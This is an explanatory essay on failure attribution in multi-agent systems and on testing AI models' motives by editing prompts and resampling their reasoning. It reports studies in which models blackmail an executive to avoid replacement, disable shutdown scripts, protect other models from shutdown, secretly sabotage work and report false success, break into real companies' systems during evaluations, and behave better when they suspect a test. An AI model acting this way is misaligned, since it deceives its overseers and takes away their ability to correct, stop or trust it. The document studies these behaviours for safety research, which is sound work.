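Some researchers doubt that a failed run has one correct attribution. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%.

They argue that many of these disagreements are legitimate. One analyst may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. The analysts then have different successful runs in mind, so they identify different steps as the point where the agents went wrong. This is the problem of choosing a replacement value, because the "correct action" is whatever the analyst would have put in place of the recorded one.

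But experts can also disagree because some of them are wrong, and agreement doesn't establish a cause either. In Shen and colleagues' study, the two newest judges gave the same answer for 52 of 57 runs, but each found the step with the largest drop in the chance of success in only 3 of the 47 failures. Shen and colleagues also tested ten of a human annotator's labels, and five were at steps where the chance of success did not fall. When a log has several plausible readings, they are best treated as hypotheses to test by rerunning the agent.

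Rerunning a trajectory may show that no single step stands out as the cause of the failure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call one version of this "diffuse causation". They attribute the harm only to the whole set of agents, because it comes from the interaction of many actions that were each reasonable.

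Suppose 13 agents each spend $900 from a shared budget of $10,000, and none can see what the others spend. The total is $11,700. Removing any one agent's spending leaves $10,800, which is still over budget, so no agent passes the but-for test. With 12 agents, the total is $10,800, and removing any one agent's spending leaves $9,900, so every agent passes. The test doesn't single out an agent in either case, and the sensible fix is to let the agents see the remaining budget.

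Better logs can help when the record is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to find, but Reid and colleagues say that logs can't identify a decisive step when none exists. They recommend deciding in advance who will answer for the system, such as its owner or the person who approved it. It is then clear who has to act after a failure, and no one has to claim that an investigation found a single cause.

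Du and Chen's system can attribute an outcome to a set of commands. It first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which removes preempted backups. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining commands whose removal would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding some other commands fixed as witnesses. Each member gets a degree of responsibility of

1 / (size of the set + number of witnesses)

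If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The system would treat the wrong date and the wrong name equally if both mistakes reached the final booking. As with Chockler and Halpern's measure, the degrees need not add up to 1.

### A place to start

A developer still has to start somewhere, and a list of 20 contributing steps is not much help. In and colleagues partly accept this. They rank steps by how many experts marked them, and suggest that developers start at the top. The ranking takes each expert about 31 minutes for each of the longer runs, and it has the same weaknesses as reading a log.

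Shen and colleagues instead look, in each failed run, for the earliest step after which starting over with only the steps left in the budget would be at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. This step need not be the cause of the failure. Calculations from their measurements suggest that restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the judges would also interrupt runs that were about to succeed.

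They then actually restarted the agent in the 30 runs that had such a point. It succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. This works even when the chance of success falls gradually, because it only requires recognizing that continuing is no longer a good choice. Finding the point takes hundreds of reruns, so for now the method is better suited to studying failures than to rescuing every run.

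A developer also needs to know what to change, and a single step is a reasonable place to start if the developer reruns the task after each fix. In the case of the ruined trip, correcting the date and rerunning the booking would reveal the wrong name. Searching for a decisive step does harm only if it leads the developer to stop after the first fix.

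## Testing a model's motive by changing its prompt or its written reasoning

An investigator who has found the step where an agent went wrong may still not know why the agent took it. If a coding agent deletes a file, it may have misread an instruction or been hiding a mistake, and a developer would respond differently in each case. Investigators can't delete a motive and rerun the agent, as they could with an entry in a log, so they change something that might have produced the motive, such as an email in the prompt, or something that might express it, such as a sentence in the model's written reasoning.

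### A threat, a goal and an affair

In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment with 16 language models. Each played Alex, an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and was about to shut Alex down and replace it. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic tested two possible reasons for the blackmail. One was the threat of replacement. The other was a conflict of goals, in which the model had instructions to serve American interests while the company was adopting a more global strategy. The table shows how often six of the models used blackmail in 100 runs of each condition.

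| Model | Threat and conflict | Threat alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 0% |

Someone who tested only Opus 4 might conclude that the conflict hardly matters, but with only GPT-4.1 they would conclude that blackmail depends on it. The Opus 4 result is also less clear than it looks, because the threat alone produced blackmail in 86% of runs. The conflict could therefore add at most 14 percentage points, however strong a reason it was.

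To find out whether the conflict alone was sufficient, we need x, the blackmail rate with the conflict and no threat. The interaction term is 0.96 − 0.86 − x = 0.10 − x for Opus 4 and 0.80 − x for GPT-4.1. If x is close to 0, GPT-4.1's blackmail requires both reasons, as in an AND failure. If x is close to 0.8, the conflict explains all of GPT-4.1's blackmail. For Opus 4, a high x would mean that either reason is nearly enough, as in an OR failure, and that removing the conflict failed to reveal a real cause.

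Anthropic's main report gives the rate for conflict alone in a different scenario, where the model could leak military blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal. The emails guaranteed that nobody would replace the model, and the leak would not have increased its influence. Opus 4 still leaked the documents in 57% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 99%. Conflict alone can therefore cause serious misbehaviour, but we can't use these rates for x, because a model may be more willing to leak a document than to blackmail someone.

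The result also depends on which goal creates the conflict. Anthropic gave Opus 4 eight different goals in the leaking scenario, and its leaking rate ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when the goal was to protect individual autonomy.

What replaces the removed text matters here too. Anthropic removed the threat by adding emails promising that the model would stay in place. It removed the conflict by deleting the goal from the instructions and describing the new system as having the same priorities as the old one. For GPT-4.1, the drop from 80% to about 0% could come from either of those changes or from both.

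The researchers had also revised their prompts repeatedly to make Opus 4 and an older Claude model misbehave more. After this kind of tuning, almost any edit may lower the rate of misbehavior, even one unrelated to motive. A placebo edit, such as changing the company's industry, would show how much of a drop to expect from editing alone.

Other parts of the scenario were enabling conditions. Blackmail was possible only because Alex could read about the affair. The emails also ruled out gentler options by suggesting that colleagues had failed to persuade Kyle and that the chief executive was unreachable. Deleting the emails about the affair would prevent this kind of blackmail in every model, but would not show why a model wanted to stop the shutdown.

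Even the threat is not itself a motive, because models could respond to it for different reasons. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others reasoned that they had been good for the company, or doubted that the new system had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of reasons and could not determine how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive.

These rates describe models from 2025. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But newer models often recognise the story. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said that it was in a test, according to a passage Willison quotes from the model's documentation.

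### Blocking a behaviour or removing its cause

Anthropic also tried instructing Opus 4 not to spread personal affairs or use them as leverage. With the threat and the conflict both present, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. This differs from removing the threat, because the instruction counteracts the possible cause but leaves it in place. The drop therefore doesn't rule out the threat as a cause.

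The distinction is central to a dispute about whether AI models resist being shut down. The research group Palisade gave models maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Even when the prompt told models not to interfere with the shutdown, some interfered in up to 97% of trials.

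Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to fetch the next problem, which allowed the shutdown to happen. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| Clearer instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
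| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The team concluded that the model resisted shutdown because its instructions were ambiguous, not because it had a drive to survive. It had instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, but none on which took priority.

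The last three rows support this conclusion to different degrees. Let R be resistance, T an unfinished task, S a survival drive and I an overriding instruction that the model obeys. Suppose that either the task or the drive is enough to cause resistance:

R = max(T, S) × (1 − I)

When I = 1, R is 0 whatever T and S are, so we can't use the third and fourth rows to determine whether a survival drive is present. In the last row there is no unfinished task and no overriding instruction, so R = S. The model complied every time, so S = 0. This row is much better evidence about motive because the unfinished task, a possible cause, is removed rather than blocked by an instruction.

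This still leaves open the possibility that resistance requires both an unfinished task and some wish to survive. In that case, R = min(T, S) × (1 − I), and finishing the task brings R to 0 even when S = 1. An investigator could test this by adding the warning about replacement to the second row, where 16% of runs were non-compliant and the rate had room to rise. The team instead added the warning to the clearer instruction, reasoning that a strong survival drive would cause resistance despite that instruction. The result is good evidence against a drive that strong, but a weaker one could still have contributed to the original behaviour.

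Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions had mixed results. Thorstad (2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*) reports that without an instruction to comply with shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding that instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

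DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test and found it less effective than its own wording. With the DeepMind wording, neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini resisted in 500 runs. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a replication in Palisade's environment, where o4-mini's resistance rate fell from about 15% to 0%, with 100 runs of each prompt. With so few runs, a true rate of up to about 3% is hard to rule out.

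Critics replied that when an instruction stops a behaviour, it may have overridden the motive, so the result doesn't show that the motive was absent. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals will tend to avoid shutdown, even without an instinct to survive, because they can't achieve much once they are off. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is already reasoning this way. Developers can forbid that one action in the prompt, but they can't list every harmful action that might help with a task.

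The DeepMind side answered that the source of the goal matters. If a model resists only because a user gave it a task, and a plain sentence reliably stops it, developers have a practical means of control that they would lack if the model had a lasting goal of its own. Palisade had attributed the behaviour to unfinished tasks, not to a survival drive. The two groups therefore largely agree about the cause but disagree about how worrying the behaviour is, and rerunning the experiment can't settle that. Thorstad thinks the evidence for catastrophic risk is weak, since the study covered a single harmless task and the stubborn resistance came mostly from one model.

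Other researchers at DeepMind tested removal more directly by taking out the parts of a prompt that stressed how important the goal was. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that sabotage for self-preservation then dropped to almost nothing. But the same article describes a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown without any such language. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with before. Stressing the goal may therefore be necessary for models to protect themselves but not for them to protect other models.

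### Resampling the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a model writes that its survival comes first and then blackmails Kyle, that sentence looks like the reason for the blackmail. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such sentences affect what a model does. The study ran four reasoning models on a version of the blackmail scenario and collected 20 runs from each that ended in blackmail.

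For each sentence in a run, they kept everything before it and had the model continue from there 100 times. This is on-policy resampling, applied to a sentence instead of an agent's action. Because every continuation starts from the same text, chance alone determines which sentence the model writes next, so the comparison resembles a randomised trial. The first measure of a sentence's importance is

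importance = KL(outcomes after a different sentence ‖ outcomes with the original sentence)

The outcomes are six kinds of response, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × ln[ p(a) / q(a) ]

If there were only two outcomes and replacing a sentence lowered the blackmail rate from 60% to 50%, that sentence's importance would be about 0.02. A value of 0 means the sentence made no difference. The measure is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence encouraged blackmail or discouraged it.

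By this measure, all kinds of sentence were about equally important. One reason is that a model can repeat an idea a few lines after the investigator removes it, just as the refund agent can make its decision again. Macar and colleagues therefore measured how persistent each idea was, which they call its resilience:

1. Resample from the sentence onwards.
2. Look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
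3. If it is similar enough, resample from that point and add 1 to the count.
4. Stop when the idea no longer appears, or at a fixed limit.

Sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Plans were harder to remove. The second measure, importance++, uses the same formula but counts only continuations in which nothing similar to the original sentence ever appears.

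When the idea was fully absent, plans had the clearest effect on the outcome, and self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-outcome example, a score in that range means a change of 2 to 4 percentage points from a blackmail rate of 60%. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisations, and that the decision comes from noticing the affair and planning to use it.

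The researchers also tested the effect of adding a sentence. Earlier studies had often inserted handwritten text, such as a line saying that the model is unsure. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, sentences that were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context had almost no effect. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model and chose one that expressed doubt or an ethical concern. Some types of these sampled sentences eliminated the harmful behaviour.

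An investigator who had tried only handwritten doubts might have concluded that doubt has no influence on the model. Resampled doubts had more effect partly because models often ignored text that didn't fit. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no effect on the next few lines, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. But resampled sentences may be more specific to the situation, so their larger effect may come partly from their content and not only from the model having written them.

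### From the sentence to the motive

Suppose the emails about the shutdown give a model a motive to protect itself, and this motive leads it both to write a sentence about survival in its reasoning and to blackmail Kyle. The sentence is then a symptom of the motive. Deleting it doesn't change whether the model blackmails Kyle, because the emails that produce the motive are still in the prompt. The sentence can therefore have almost no effect on the blackmail even if the motive has a large effect.

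This is a practical concern because of how the researchers labelled sentences. One of their examples of a plan is to threaten Kyle with exposure unless he cancels the wipe. The threat is meant to prevent the shutdown, but the sentence is labelled as a plan, which is an influential category, rather than as self-preservation. Removing general statements about survival can therefore leave the aim of surviving in the text.

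Analyzing only the runs where an idea never returns creates another problem, because those runs may differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose an investigator removes a sentence that has no effect, generates 100 continuations, and discards any where the idea returns.

| What the continuation dwells on | Runs | Runs where the idea never returns | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown | 50 | 10 | 90% |
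| The rest of the inbox | 50 | 40 | 30% |

Over all 100 runs, the blackmail rate is 60%, the same as with the original sentence, but in the 50 runs that remain, it is (9 + 12) / 50 = 42%. The sentence would therefore get an importance of about 0.07, more than 20 times the highest value for self-preservation, even though it had no effect.

In this example, the selection exaggerates the effect, so it can't explain a result near zero. But selection can also hide a real effect. A model that goes straight to writing its threat has fewer chances to mention survival again, so discarding runs could leave too many that ended in blackmail. Macar and colleagues' repeated resampling should reduce both distortions, because it replaces an idea where it returns instead of discarding the run. A stricter version would keep every run and replace each recurrence as it appeared, so that the outcomes without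 the idea would be evidence of its effect.

As a separate check, the researchers inserted statements about self-preservation that they had either written themselves or sampled from the model. Both kinds also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. This makes selection a less likely explanation for the null result. It doesn't settle the question of motive, since a model that already has a reason to act may not act differently when that reason is repeated.

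The conclusion is also limited because all the original runs ended in blackmail. The experiment tests what sustained the behaviour in those runs, but doesn't compare them with runs where the model considered the same emails and accepted the shutdown.

*Thought Branches* also examines how a hint can affect a model's answer even when the model never mentions it. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points, and for each they found a run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of that run's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish.

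The more sentences the researchers copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning.

Deleting one of many similar training examples reveals very little, and if a motive works in the same way, so will ablating one sentence at a time. Macar and colleagues describe a null finding about written statements, and don't claim to have shown that the models lack a drive for self-preservation. They argue that the finding is still some evidence against the motive, because a model working through a complicated situation often has to write its goals down to use them.

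That argument may weaken as models gain more control over what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models the company has tested at controlling the contents of their reasoning.

### Changing what a model believes

A model's stated belief can mislead an investigator in the same way as a stated motive. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they often wrote that everything around them was simulated. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to that belief. A reader commenting on *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected that written reasoning can't establish what a model believed, and asked whether Anthropic had tried inserting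 the opposite belief to see if the attack stopped.

In September, Anthropic published experiments of this kind and withdrew its earlier claim. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, added signs that the internet was real, and resampled the next five turns. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

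If the model had acted only because it was confident that nothing was real, weakening that confidence should have made it more cautious. But when the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The belief did affect the model's behavior, but only when the evidence against it left no room for doubt. An investigator who had tried only one of these edits would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

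A second model, which Anthropic has not released, stopped attacking a company after recognising the company's name. When the researchers resampled from that point, the model wound down the attack within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. They then wrote the start of the model's next reasoning themselves.

| Change | Runs in which the attack wound down |
|---|---|
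| None | 5.5% |
| Company details edited to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning starts with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning starts by saying the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning starts by saying the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral statement acts as a placebo, so the best estimate of the effect of saying the situation is real is the difference between 14% and 100%. That effect is still very large, whereas handwritten sentences did very little in *Thought Branches*. The experiments used different models, but the content of the sentences probably matters too. A model can easily continue as before after a vague expression of doubt, but a flat statement that the target is real answers the question it was reasoning about.

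The result shows that this belief would have been enough to stop the attack, but not that a sincere belief in the simulation caused the attack. The model might have been trying to finish its task and looking for a reason to think the attack was allowed, and the inserted sentence would have blocked that too.

To test that explanation, the researchers made another edit, changing the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they resampled from shortly after its original target went offline, the model gave up within four turns in every run. This suggests that the lack of an acceptable way to stop contributed to what followed, as the unfinished maths problems did in the shutdown tests.

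The apparent effect of an edit can also depend on its timing. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in the task, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It did so in 55% of runs if one turn of its own activity came after the reminder, and in 40% if three turns did. An investigator who put the reminder in only one place could conclude that the model respects limits or that it often ignores them, depending on which place they chose.

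### Does the model think it is in a test?

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or may play along with a story it thinks is fictional. Anthropic looked for this in the 2025 blackmail scenario by asking Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test.

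These figures compare runs in which the model reached different conclusions by itself, so they don't show that the conclusion caused the behaviour. A model already inclined towards blackmail might be more likely to describe the situation as real. Asking the question did lower the blackmail rate. Even if every run without a clear answer had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been about 30%, far below the 86% or more that Opus 4 reached without the question.

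In 2026, Lynch and colleagues found a much smaller difference. In their scenario, an AI company plans an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the AI agent running the experiment has already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing a data file with zeros and then reporting success. In 12 runs, it said it might be in a test, and it sabotaged the work in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 8.

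The rates are 58% and 50%, but with so few runs the true difference could be from about −36 to +53 points. Lynch and colleagues treat the comparison as weak evidence, but they find it striking that the model with the most covert sabotage also suspected a test most often. Ten of the other 11 models showed no covert sabotage in 200 runs.

Both comparisons rely on the model's written output, which may not reveal that the model suspects a test. Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness in the network's activations and suppress them, a technique called steering. They might record activations on pairs of texts that differ only in whether they describe a scenario as real or fictional, then use the differences to find a direction associated with test awareness. While the model works, they shift its activations in the opposite direction.

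*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model mention tests less often and sometimes increased its rate of misaligned responses. On one set of tests, the rate rose from 0% to roughly 8%. At least some of the model's apparent improvement over earlier models had depended on its recognising the tests.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing the signals made the model more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful instructions from a developer, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Test awareness may therefore have made the model more careful about other people's harmful requests but done little to restrain its own harmful behaviour.

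Steering might also have made the model more compliant for reasons unrelated to tests. Pushing the activations by the same amount in random directions would help separate the two explanations. In its documentation for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's activations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

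Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, checked steering on a model whose deployment behaviour they already knew. They had trained it to add type hints, a kind of label in code, more often during tests than in real use. When they steered it with a direction taken from the model before this training, it wrote code in tests as it would in deployment. Steering can therefore reveal behaviour that a model doesn't show when it recognises a test.

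A null result from steering is harder to interpret. If behaviour doesn't change, test awareness may not have influenced it, or the network may have detected the test through other signals that steering didn't change. Hua et al. knew what their model would do outside a test because they had trained it to behave that way, but an investigator studying a new model is still trying to find that out.
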